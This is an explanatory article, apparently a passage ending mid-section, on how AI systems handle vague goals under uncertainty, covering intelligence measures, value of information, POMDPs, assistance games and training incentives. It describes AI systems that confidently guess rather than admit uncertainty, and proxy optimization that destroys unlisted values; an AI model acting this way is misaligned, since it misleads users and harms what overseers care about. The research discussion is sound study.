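# Narrow and general AI: how well current systems act on vague goals under uncertainty

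## What narrow and general AI mean, and what makes a goal vague

Narrow AI performs one kind of task, or a few related kinds, that its developers chose in advance. General AI would handle a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody prepared it for. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants and coding tools, are hard to classify as either. Part of the debate about how general they are concerns tasks in which a person states a vague goal and leaves the system to work out the rest.

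Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that reads a file of sales records and returns the total for each region, and attaches forty test cases that the function must pass. The programmer has specified the input, the form of the output and the test of success, which a computer can run in a second. A manager asks the same model to "make our monthly report more useful", which leaves almost all of this open. She has not said whether the report should be more useful to the board, the sales staff or herself. "More useful" might mean shorter, or it might mean more detailed on the two regions that are losing money. She may expect a rewritten report, a new template or only a list of suggestions. She also has not named the sources of the figures, or said whether last year's comparisons have to stay, whether the model may write to colleagues for missing numbers, who approves the result, or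 when the work would be finished.

### Two accounts of generality

A chess program is clearly narrow. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, contrast IBM's chess computer Deep Blue with Garry Kasparov, the world champion it defeated. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. A language model is harder to classify. The same model can draft a contract, translate a poem and find a bug in a program, so "narrow" describes it badly. But its developers trained it on an enormous quantity of text full of contracts, translations and bug fixes, and its range may owe more to that text than to any ability to take on new kinds of task. How much this matters depends on how generality is defined.

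For Legg and Hutter it is breadth of success. They distilled many existing definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent, in their sense, is anything that acts on its surroundings and receives information back; in current usage the word means an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools and reading the results. Their formal version is

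$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is one environment and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe, with the condition that the total reward on offer in each never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. (A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it; a random string of that length almost certainly has no short program.) Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

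Deep Blue does very well in one environment, which has a small weight, and badly in the rest, so its $\Upsilon$ is very low. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, because that program earns a little reward in almost every environment.

They must weight environments unequally because there are infinitely many, and they justify their particular weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. In addition, no program can compute $K$ exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the definition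 into a usable test is not straightforward.

The reward is the more important feature for vague requests. Legg and Hutter reject building the goal into the agent, because that would limit each agent to one goal. They also reject explaining the goal in language, because that assumes too much of an arbitrary machine, and they note that explanation does not work very well with dogs or cats either. Instead, they use a reward signal that indicates how good the agent's current situation is. This is the set-up of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them.

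So every environment in the sum supplies its own reward. The agent has to discover what earns that reward, and Legg and Hutter concede that reward-based tests mix up solving a task with learning what the task is. But the agent can learn by trial and error because it receives rewards as it acts. The manager provides no such signal and may react once a month, in words, to a finished report. $E$ does include environments that reward an agent for reading her intentions correctly, but they are so complex that they get very little weight. An agent could therefore have a high $\Upsilon$ and still be poor at reading her intentions.

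Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring skill at all, however broad, because developers can "buy" any level of it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline, each task contributes

$$\text{expected value of}\;\; \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

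and the measure is the average over a chosen range of tasks, with a weight for how much each task matters. Priors are the relevant information that the system holds before training, and experience is the relevant new information that it receives during training. Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is large when the simplest program that would have performed perfectly in training needs heavy editing before it does well in the test.

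Chollet illustrates this with points on a line. A system learns that −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The rule "true if above zero" is very short and fits both points, but it fails on the next one, −0.1, which is labeled "true". A program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearest one would have been right, but it would have been longer. Preparing for an uncertain future takes a longer program than the past data alone would justify.

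On this account, generality is a matter of degree. A program that plays noughts and crosses by running through every position does not generalize, because the game holds no uncertainty for it. An image classifier that sorts new photographs of cats and dogs handles what Chollet calls "known unknowns". A robot that could walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee would handle unknown unknowns, situations that its designers had not foreseen, within one broad domain. Humans do so across domains, but they are specialized too. They find short routes through a set of points very well and do much worse when asked for the longest route. Chollet therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale and measures intelligence against the range of tasks that humans can learn. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation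 of intelligence but doubts that the intuitive notion of intelligence reduces to it.

Whether a language model counts as general depends on which account is used. If generality means breadth, however acquired, the model looks fairly general. If it means efficiency, the model's skill has to be measured relative to its training text, and nobody can say exactly how much of a given answer that text already contained. Chollet responded with a benchmark of unfamiliar grid puzzles, each with only a few worked examples. A much later successor, ARC-AGI-3, requires the agent to discover the rules itself.

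Still, each of Chollet's tasks includes a scoring function, as Legg and Hutter's environments do, and he says he does not model why a system should pursue a high score. Handling a broad range of tasks is a different ability from working out an unstated goal, and progress on the first need not improve the second.

### Well-structured and ill-structured problems

The older literature on problem solving deals more directly with the manager's kind of request. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, lists six marks of a well-structured problem, which a problem may have to a greater or lesser extent:

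1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting state, the goal and every state in between.
3. It can also represent the moves that lead from one state to another.
4. Whatever the solver may learn about the problem fits into such a representation.
5. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the solver's model of what each action does is accurate.
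6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

The sales function comes close on every count. Simon's example of the opposite case is designing a house. The architect starts with no criterion for a good design and no list of options, since the materials alone range from reinforced concrete to camel hide and ice. Drawings and models predict the finished building only roughly. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked, presumably unintentionally. The client supplies some needs and a budget, which Simon says the architect multiplies by 1.5 or 2, but the goal remains incomplete even after a long conversation between them.

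In Simon's account, architects nevertheless finish houses by breaking "house" into parts and recalling the requirements of each part as they work on it. An architect thinking about the heating, for example, recalls the indoor temperature to maintain and the coldest weather to expect. The heating is then a well-structured problem, although the whole design never becomes one. The characteristic fault of this method is that a later decision can break a requirement that an earlier one had met, and the architect may not notice.

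Simon finds the same pattern in chess. Choosing a single move by maximizing a scoring formula is a well-structured problem, but playing a whole game is less so, because moves on a real board can't be taken back and the opponent's replies keep changing the problem. He suggests that well-structured problems hardly exist in nature, and that the problems we call well structured are ill-structured ones that someone has already formalized for the solver. On this view, the programmer did part of the work herself when she wrote the forty test cases, before the model began.

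Simon's conclusion is optimistic about machines. The boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague, and he sees no reason to think that ill-structured problems demand a new kind of mechanism. Stephen Reed, who re-examined the claim after more than forty years of further research, agrees that the same principles of information processing apply to all problems, but adds that they apply differently as problems become more ill structured. Simon's argument is about what sort of mechanism could suffice, not how well any particular system performs. He also leaves out the general question of understanding instructions in ordinary language, which is a good part of the difficulty with the monthly report.

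### Goal, context and constraints

A specification is everything an agent receives about a task. It has three parts. The goal covers the intended end state, what the agent must deliver and what counts as finished. Context is the information needed to do the work, such as which files, people and systems are involved. Constraints cover permitted actions, rules on access and approval, and things that must stay as they are. Any of the three may be ambiguous, with several reasonable readings, or missing. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a set of experiments on this scheme, and the monthly report supplies an example of each case.

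| | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | "Make the report more useful" | "Here is the monthly report", with no word on what to do with it |
| **Context** | "Use the latest sales figures", when two spreadsheets cover the same month | A request to compare sales with the budget, and no budget or hint of where it is |
| **Constraints** | "Leave out anything sensitive", when pay by team may or may not count | Only the finance department may change published totals, and nobody mentions it |

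The cells differ in how easily an agent could notice the gap. Ambiguous wording is in the request for the agent to read, and the agent finds out that a budget file is missing as soon as it looks for it. But if the request doesn't mention a prohibition, the agent can finish the whole job without seeing any sign of it.

Huang and colleagues point out that information missing from the user's message can reach the model through standing guidance, tool descriptions or tool outputs. Much of this information passes through the harness, the software that manages the model's context, tools and step-by-step loop.

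Terms vary between research groups. Huang and colleagues call a task underspecified if information is either ambiguous or missing. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) use the word only for missing information and count inputs as a fourth part, separate from context. They also sort gaps by consequence, running agents on each altered task to see whether they consistently fail, sometimes fail or reliably succeed anyway. This is a useful correction to the table because many gaps are harmless, such as the typeface the manager didn't specify.

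### Kinds of uncertainty

Suppose the agent considers deleting a long appendix from the report. It may be uncertain about the user's aims (whether the manager wants the appendix), the state of the world (whether another department reads it), and the result of the action (whether the deletion will break a spreadsheet that draws on those pages). Simon similarly distinguishes information in instructions from information about the external world, and divides the latter into changes that happen anyway and the effects of the solver's own acts. Asking the manager can settle what she wants, checking the distribution list may settle who reads the appendix, and deleting it from a copy would show what breaks.

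Uncertain situations also differ in whether the odds are known. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the player knows the odds. One head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins have an unknown bias, the player has to estimate it from the results. If each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, two heads is the better guess.

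The agent with the monthly report is worse off than a player with biased coins because it doesn't know the odds of the different things the manager might mean, and it doesn't have many low-stakes rounds in which to estimate them. Its list of possibilities may also be incomplete, which is Chollet's unknown unknown. For example, the manager may want a report that her successor can produce without help, and the agent may never think of that.

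Chance also affects measurements of agents, because the same system can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. A common measure, pass@3, is the share of tasks that a system solves in at least one of three independent attempts. It doesn't show how consistently the system succeeds. Huang and colleagues compare an erratic system that succeeds once in three attempts on every task with a consistent one that always succeeds on a third of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Their average success is the same, but pass@3 is 100% for the erratic system and 33% for the consistent one. A high pass@3 is useful for the sales function, because running the test cases will show which attempt worked. The manager has no such test and would have to read all three reports.

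## Theory: why an incomplete goal is hard for any agent

A vague request could reflect several aims, and the agent can't be certain which one the user has. In decision theory, the agent gives each possible aim a probability and each action a value under each aim, then picks the action with the highest expected value. It can also gather more information or ask the user before choosing. Even a perfect reasoner would sometimes guess wrong, because the request doesn't contain enough information to identify the user's aim.

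### What a question is worth

The value of information is the most that a decision-maker should pay to learn something before acting. For a complete and correct answer it is

$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\max_a U(a,\theta)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[U(a,\theta)\big]$$

where $\theta$ is what the user wants, $a$ is an action, $U$ is the value of that action given that aim, and $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ is the average over the agent's probabilities. In the left-hand term the agent learns $\theta$ and then acts. In the right-hand term it has to choose one action for every possible $\theta$.

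Suppose a user writes "Clear the old files". The agent thinks there is a 0.7 chance that she wants them deleted and a 0.3 chance that she wants them archived. The values below are illustrative.

| | She meant "delete" (0.7) | She meant "archive" (0.3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delete** | 10 | −40 | −5 |
| **Archive** | 6 | 10 | 7.2 |
| **Ask, then do as she says** | 10 | 10 | 10, minus the cost of asking |

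Deleting the files averages 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, and archiving them averages 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.2. An agent that acts on the likeliest reading deletes the files, which is the worst action available. A perfect answer raises the average from 7.2 to 10, so the agent should ask when the delay and interruption together would lower the average by less than 2.8. Otherwise it should archive the files without asking.

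Now suppose that a question costs 1, and change only the probability that she wants the files deleted:

| Probability of "delete" | Delete | Archive | Value of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −30 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | −5 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 6.04 | 0.5 |

Asking is worthwhile only when the probability that she wants deletion is between 0.25 and 0.98. The question is worth more at 0.9 than at 0.7, even though the agent is surer of her meaning, because archiving is more likely to disappoint her and deletion is still too dangerous. A rule such as "ask when less than 80% sure" would skip the question at 0.9, where asking is worth more than in the other three cases.

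Users sometimes misunderstand a question and answer it wrongly. If the user does this one time in ten, the value of asking her, at the original probability of 0.7, falls from 2.8 to 1.02. If she does it one time in five, asking is worth nothing, because information has value here only if it could change the agent's action. Hearing "delete" would make the agent only about 90% sure, and deletion is the better choice only above 92.6%, so the agent archives the files whatever she says.

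These calculations all use the agent's own probabilities. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.99 to deletion being the intended action when its evidence supports 0.7. If asking reduces the payoff by 1, the agent won't ask. It deletes the files, expecting a payoff of 9.5, but gets −5 on average. If it never considered archiving, it will calculate that asking is worth exactly zero.

### Planning when the state is hidden

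Most tasks involve a long sequence of actions, observations and perhaps several questions. The usual starting model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probability $T(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and a reward $R(s,a)$. The agent may be unsure what its actions will do, but it always knows the current state.

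In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent no longer knows the current state for certain. A POMDP adds a set of observations and the probability $O(s',a,o)$ of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a robot in an office building, which may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor without knowing which. When a request is vague, the hidden state includes the user's aim.

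The agent copes by keeping a belief $b$, a probability for every state, and revising it after each step:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

Suppose the agent first opens the folder and finds a notice about keeping records. Such notices appear in 10% of folders that users want deleted and 60% of those they want archived. The probability of "delete" therefore falls from 0.7 to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.18) = 0.28. Kaelbling and colleagues show that a correctly computed belief contains all the useful information in the agent's history. They also don't distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since most actions do both. For example, asking for directions tells a robot where it is but also delays its arrival.

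Comparing single steps by their immediate value of information can therefore lead an agent to choose a worse plan. In the file example, looking in the folder is worth nothing by itself, because the agent archives the files whether or not it finds a notice. But if the agent can also ask a question that reduces its payoff by 2, its best plan without looking is to ask, for a payoff of 8. If it looks first, it can skip the question whenever it finds a notice, which raises the average payoff to 8.22. The agent finds this gain only if it considers looking and asking together.

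Planning is harder when the agent can't observe the state directly. An agent that always knows the state can start from the last step and work backwards, finding the best action for each state separately. When the state is hidden, the plan has to cover every possible sequence of observations. With three actions and two possible observations, a five-step plan has 31 decision points, and there are about 600 trillion such plans. Good algorithms rule out most plans without examining them, but this can only help so much. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that the fully observed problem takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. They also proved that the partially observed version is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of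 memory. A fast general method is therefore even less likely to exist for it than for NP-complete problems.

Settling for a nearly optimal plan doesn't avoid this difficulty in general. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several kinds of POMDP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within a constant factor of the best. Some of these results are unconditional, while others depend on widely believed conjectures about computation.

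### Stated goals as evidence

A POMDP can treat the user as part of the environment, as a source of answers. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead makes the user a second player. In this model, now usually called an assistance game, a human and a robot both receive the reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $a^H$ and $a^R$ are their actions. Only the human observes $\theta$, but both know the probability distribution it came from and see each other's actions. The robot gains by learning about $\theta$ and the human gains by teaching, although the reward has no separate term for either.

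In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose that the robot initially considers every $\theta$ equally likely, and that the true value is 0.52. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that assumes the human is simply maximising the value of those two items learns only that $\theta$ is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. But the human could instead make one of each, worth 1. If the robot infers that the human values the two kinds almost equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's choice loses 0.04 on the first two items but gains 3.2 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as an expert would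 in isolation is not always the best way to teach a robot, even one that expects expert behaviour.

A request is also an action, and a user may keep hers short because she expects the agent to ask about anything important. If the agent expects complete instructions, it will misread the short request. The optimal solution assumes that both players have agreed on such conventions beforehand, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave how to reach them to later work. They show that the game reduces to a POMDP in which the robot needs to track only the state of the world and its belief about $\theta$. This is exponentially easier than the general problem of two cooperating agents with private information, though POMDPs are still hard to solve.

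Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply similar reasoning to a goal that someone has written down. Their engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward function with weights $\tilde{w}$, having in mind a training environment $\tilde{M}$ that contains only dirt, grass and the target. The robot treats these weights as evidence about her true weights $w^*$, on the assumption that

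$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\,]\big)$$

Here $\xi$ is a path the robot might take, $\phi(\xi)$ lists its features, such as its length and the grass crossed, and $\pi$ gives the paths that Alice expects from the reward she wrote. She is more likely to write a reward function that produces behaviour she would like in the training environment. $\beta$ is larger if she is better at writing reward functions.

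In the test environment, 5% of the squares are lava. A robot that takes the written reward literally may drive through them. The inference method instead makes the robot uncertain about lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so Alice's failure to forbid it is no evidence that she doesn't mind it. In simple simulations, robots that used the method and planned cautiously avoided the lava reliably. They also coped when lava appeared only as an unusual pattern in 50 sensor features, provided that Alice had based the reward on the raw readings. When a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse.

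Listeners reason about speech in much the same way, as the 2017 paper notes. People usually take "some of the apples are red" to mean that some aren't, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. The meaning of "clear the old files" also depends on context. If the user was thinking of a folder full of duplicates, deleting or archiving them would have suited her equally well, so her instruction is little guide to what she would want done with a folder of signed contracts.

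Uncertainty about the reward doesn't by itself make an agent cautious. An agent that can learn nothing more and maximizes average reward behaves exactly as though the average reward function were certainly correct. In the file example, the agent held back from deletion because it already had the figure of −40. The average weight on lava may be close to zero, so it would give the agent little reason to avoid lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst reward function in a sample of plausible ones, but it then avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. They expect it would be better to use the uncertainty to ask the designer follow-up questions.

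### When the goal leaves something out

A proxy is a stated goal that stands in for the real one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models it as an imperfect approximation to a true reward that is too complex to write down exactly. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study proxies that omit some of what the human values. They describe the world by $L$ attributes, all of which the human values, and give the agent a proxy that covers only $J < L$ of them. The human's utility $U$ increases with every attribute, but so does a constraint function $C$, and only states where $C(s) \le 0$ are possible. The attributes therefore compete for limited resources. Each attribute $i$ also has a minimum value $b_i$.

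Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. None of the four can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement quality. If these two start at 3 each and the other two at 6.4, utility starts at 18.8. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, utility first rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement quality are at 7.07 and diversity and well-being are at zero.

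Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization of a proxy settles on some final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. This alone needn't be a disaster, since the floor may be tolerable. Their main theorem concerns the case in which the loss has no limit. It assumes that $U$, $C$ and the proxy are continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes they cover. Its central condition is that for every utility level $u$, the set of possible states worth at least $u$ is compact, which here means closed and bounded. This condition holds if and only if, for every such proxy, every omitted attribute and every level $u$, a low enough floor on that attribute guarantees that optimization by any algorithm eventually brings utility down to $u$ or below.

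Loosely, compactness means that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad. The condition would fail if the system could always exchange one unit of well-being for one unit of revenue and the designers valued the two equally, because it could then keep doing so forever without loss. The condition holds, under some further assumptions, if each attribute brings less and less utility per unit of resources as it grows, with the return approaching zero.

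Two remedies work in the model. First, the agent can keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. Any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain, but the agent has to avoid disturbing a large number of things nobody has listed. Second, the human can revise the proxy at regular intervals. This works if the agent wastes no resources and moves slowly compared with the human's reactions, and if the human always names the attributes that matter most at that moment. If the agent can wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain elsewhere, revision guarantees nothing, and the only safe policy is to switch the agent off immediately. In the file example, archiving is rather like the first remedy because it keeps the files recoverable, and asking is like the second.

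### Priors and computation

Critics can fairly ask where this approach gets its probabilities, since an agent given a request like the manager's doesn't know the odds. *Inverse Reward Design* concedes that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior, meaning the agent's probabilities before it sees any evidence, gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) still assumes a prior over true rewards and a feasible way to update it. To interpret what people do, the agent also needs a model of how they act on their aims.

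A possible reply is to learn both from data. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistance game in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. Only the human sees a plan of the house. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work, and nobody could write down a probability for each, so a neural network learned from a set of houses to predict which block belongs in each place. Models of the human that assumed nearly optimal play predicted real people badly and built far too fast. The best results came from combining planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people.

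The same experiment addresses the objection that exact planning is intractable. A standard reinforcement learning method failed almost completely because wrong blocks lost points, so the assistant learned to build little or nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then built an assistant that predicted the goal separately from choosing its actions, and used those predictions to search through possible moves. With a simulated partner, the new assistant built about 27% of each house and cut the partner's building actions from 200 to 158. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert.

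This is good evidence that approximate methods can work where exact ones can't, at least for a goal with very regular structure. Houses resemble one another, and every correct block earned exactly one point during training, whereas a business report has no such score. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest, as future work, training language models in a similar game, with one model playing the user and another judging the result.

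Other replies are mathematical. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), planning over beliefs is still too slow to do while a robot is working, but the paper gives an exact solution for problems in which a single step can resolve the uncertainty. The file example with a perfect answer is such a problem, because one question resolves the uncertainty. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a repeated game in which preferences may change between rounds. Their algorithms run in polynomial time and, in the long run, earn at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the reward from the best fixed pair of policies. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The guarantee also requires the human to follow a prescribed algorithm and the assistant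 to see the reward after every round, both of which are rare when users make vague requests.

### Trained models

The theory describes an agent that assigns a probability to every aim and a value to every outcome, then combines them. A trained language model may do none of this explicitly. Its habits come from its training, which may have rewarded guessing over asking. Given the assumed values, the figure of 2.8 can therefore be used to judge the model's behaviour but not to predict it. If a model deletes the files without asking, an observer can't tell from that alone whether it assigned a 99% probability to its reading of the request or made no estimate at all.

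The hardness results concern the worst cases of a class of problems, and everyday requests may be much easier. People face the same mathematical limits, yet the architects in Simon's example still complete their houses. The omitted-attributes theorem describes an agent that optimizes indefinitely, whereas a model that rewrites one report and stops may never reach the point where the losses begin. None of these results gives an error rate for a particular model on a particular kind of request.

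Developers can still use the theory as a design target. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) aims for agents that ask only when they expect the answer to reduce their uncertainty about the user's goal and improve their later use of tools. Researchers have to measure how much questions help in practice. Pu and colleagues divide the improvement in an agent's results by the number of questions it asked, which requires no assumption about what the model believes.

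## Why present training favours guessing over asking

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers typically show it examples of good replies, adjust it towards replies people prefer, and then have it attempt problems and reward successful attempts. Rewarding success accounts for much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming, but a model that asks the user a question usually gets the same score as one that answers wrongly.

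### Learning from a checkable reward

A checkable reward is a training signal that a computer calculates automatically, for example by running tests or comparing an answer with a known one. Training on the sales function would go roughly as follows:

1. The model receives the programmer's request and writes several separate attempts, say eight.
2. A program runs the forty test cases on each attempt. An attempt that passes all of them scores 1, and any other attempt scores 0.
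3. The training algorithm compares each score with the average for the group.
4. It changes the model's parameters slightly, so that above-average attempts become more likely and below-average ones less likely.
5. The cycle starts again with another problem.

For the comparison in step 3, many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It gives attempt $i$ the advantage

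$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's score, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group. If two of the eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. Suppose that one of the six failures is a sensible question, such as whether refunds should count towards the total. A question can't pass the test cases, so it also gets −0.58, and the model becomes less likely to ask next time. If all eight attempts score the same, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

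The cycle needs no human judge, so developers can repeat it an enormous number of times. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* adds that fixed checks are harder for models to exploit than the neural networks developers previously trained to predict human approval, and that this has made large-scale training more stable.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei turned this into a general rule he called the verifier's law. It holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five properties that make training easier: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse. A sudoku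 takes time to solve but almost none to check, whereas an essay may take longer to fact-check than to write, and a claim about a new diet could take years to test.

People can also make a task easier to verify by preparing for it, as the programmer did when she wrote her test cases. The monthly report is much harder to prepare for, because the manager can't read a thousand versions and her reaction to each one depends partly on how sales went that month.

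Wei supports the law by observing that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also says that a hard-to-verify benchmark is unlikely to become popular, so popular benchmarks include few of the tasks that could show the law to be wrong. The law is more convincing as an account of which tasks are easy to train AI on than as proof that AI can't improve at others.

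### How grading rewards a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students in an exam. If a right answer scores 1, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, then even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore rank above one that has the same knowledge but admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, though its instructions suggested that "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing false statements.

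They propose to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for an error, and to state this in the instructions. The average score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. If $t$ is 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% confident should answer, because it will score 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average. At 70% confidence the average is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should say that it doesn't know. Setting $t$ to zero brings back ordinary grading.

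The proposal concerns benchmarks, but training with checkable rewards usually uses the same kind of grading. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the reward to 1 for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate value $c$ for a safe fallback, such as declining to answer or undoing a change. Attempting the task then has a higher expected reward than the fallback only if the chance of success is above $c$. This is the penalty scheme on a different scale, since subtracting $c$ from each reward and dividing by $1-c$ gives 1 for success, 0 for the fallback and $-c/(1-c)$ for an error.

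One of their experiments used Minesweeper, a puzzle in which uncovering a mine ends the game. With no reward for stopping safely, a small language model made most of its errors in the second half of the game. By then, a cautious move that left the puzzle unfinished earned nothing, while a reckless one might still win. With $c$ at 0.5, the share of games that ended on a mine fell from 17% to 6%. The share the model solved rose from 67.4% to 77.4%, perhaps because caution kept it in winnable positions.

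Adding a fallback reward doesn't reliably work with standard algorithms. In a maze where the agent could either find the exit or walk to a nearby safe square, a reward of 0.4 for the safe square soon led it to go there every time. With one of the algorithms, a reward of 0.1 had the opposite effect, and the agent almost stopped using the square. Once nearly every attempt ends in the same way, the attempts have nearly identical scores and the algorithm has little to learn from. Arora and colleagues instead maximized

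$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E)$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of success and $p_E$ the probability of an error. The logarithms become steep when success is rare or error is almost certain, so the training signal doesn't fade there.

They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with an instruction in each prompt on how cautious to be. On problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, its error rate was 79.1% when it was told always to attempt an answer and 8.9% when it was told to avoid guessing. The share of correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points, but the model declined at least 73% of the problems when told to avoid guessing.

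Binary grading treats all errors alike, but in the file example a wrongful deletion did far more harm than an unnecessary archive. Kalai and colleagues say that ambiguous requests don't fit their definition of an error, which depends only on the prompt and the response. They give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. The exam argument still applies if the grader accepts only one reading and gives no credit for asking a question, because the model then scores best by choosing the most likely reading. In a real conversation, the user could answer the question, which might lead to a better response, but a test that ends after one response doesn't allow this.

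### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models abstain, meaning that they decline to give a definite answer when the question doesn't support one. Abstaining includes asking for clarification as well as saying "I don't know". In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, some of which lack information while others rest on a false premise or have no known answer.

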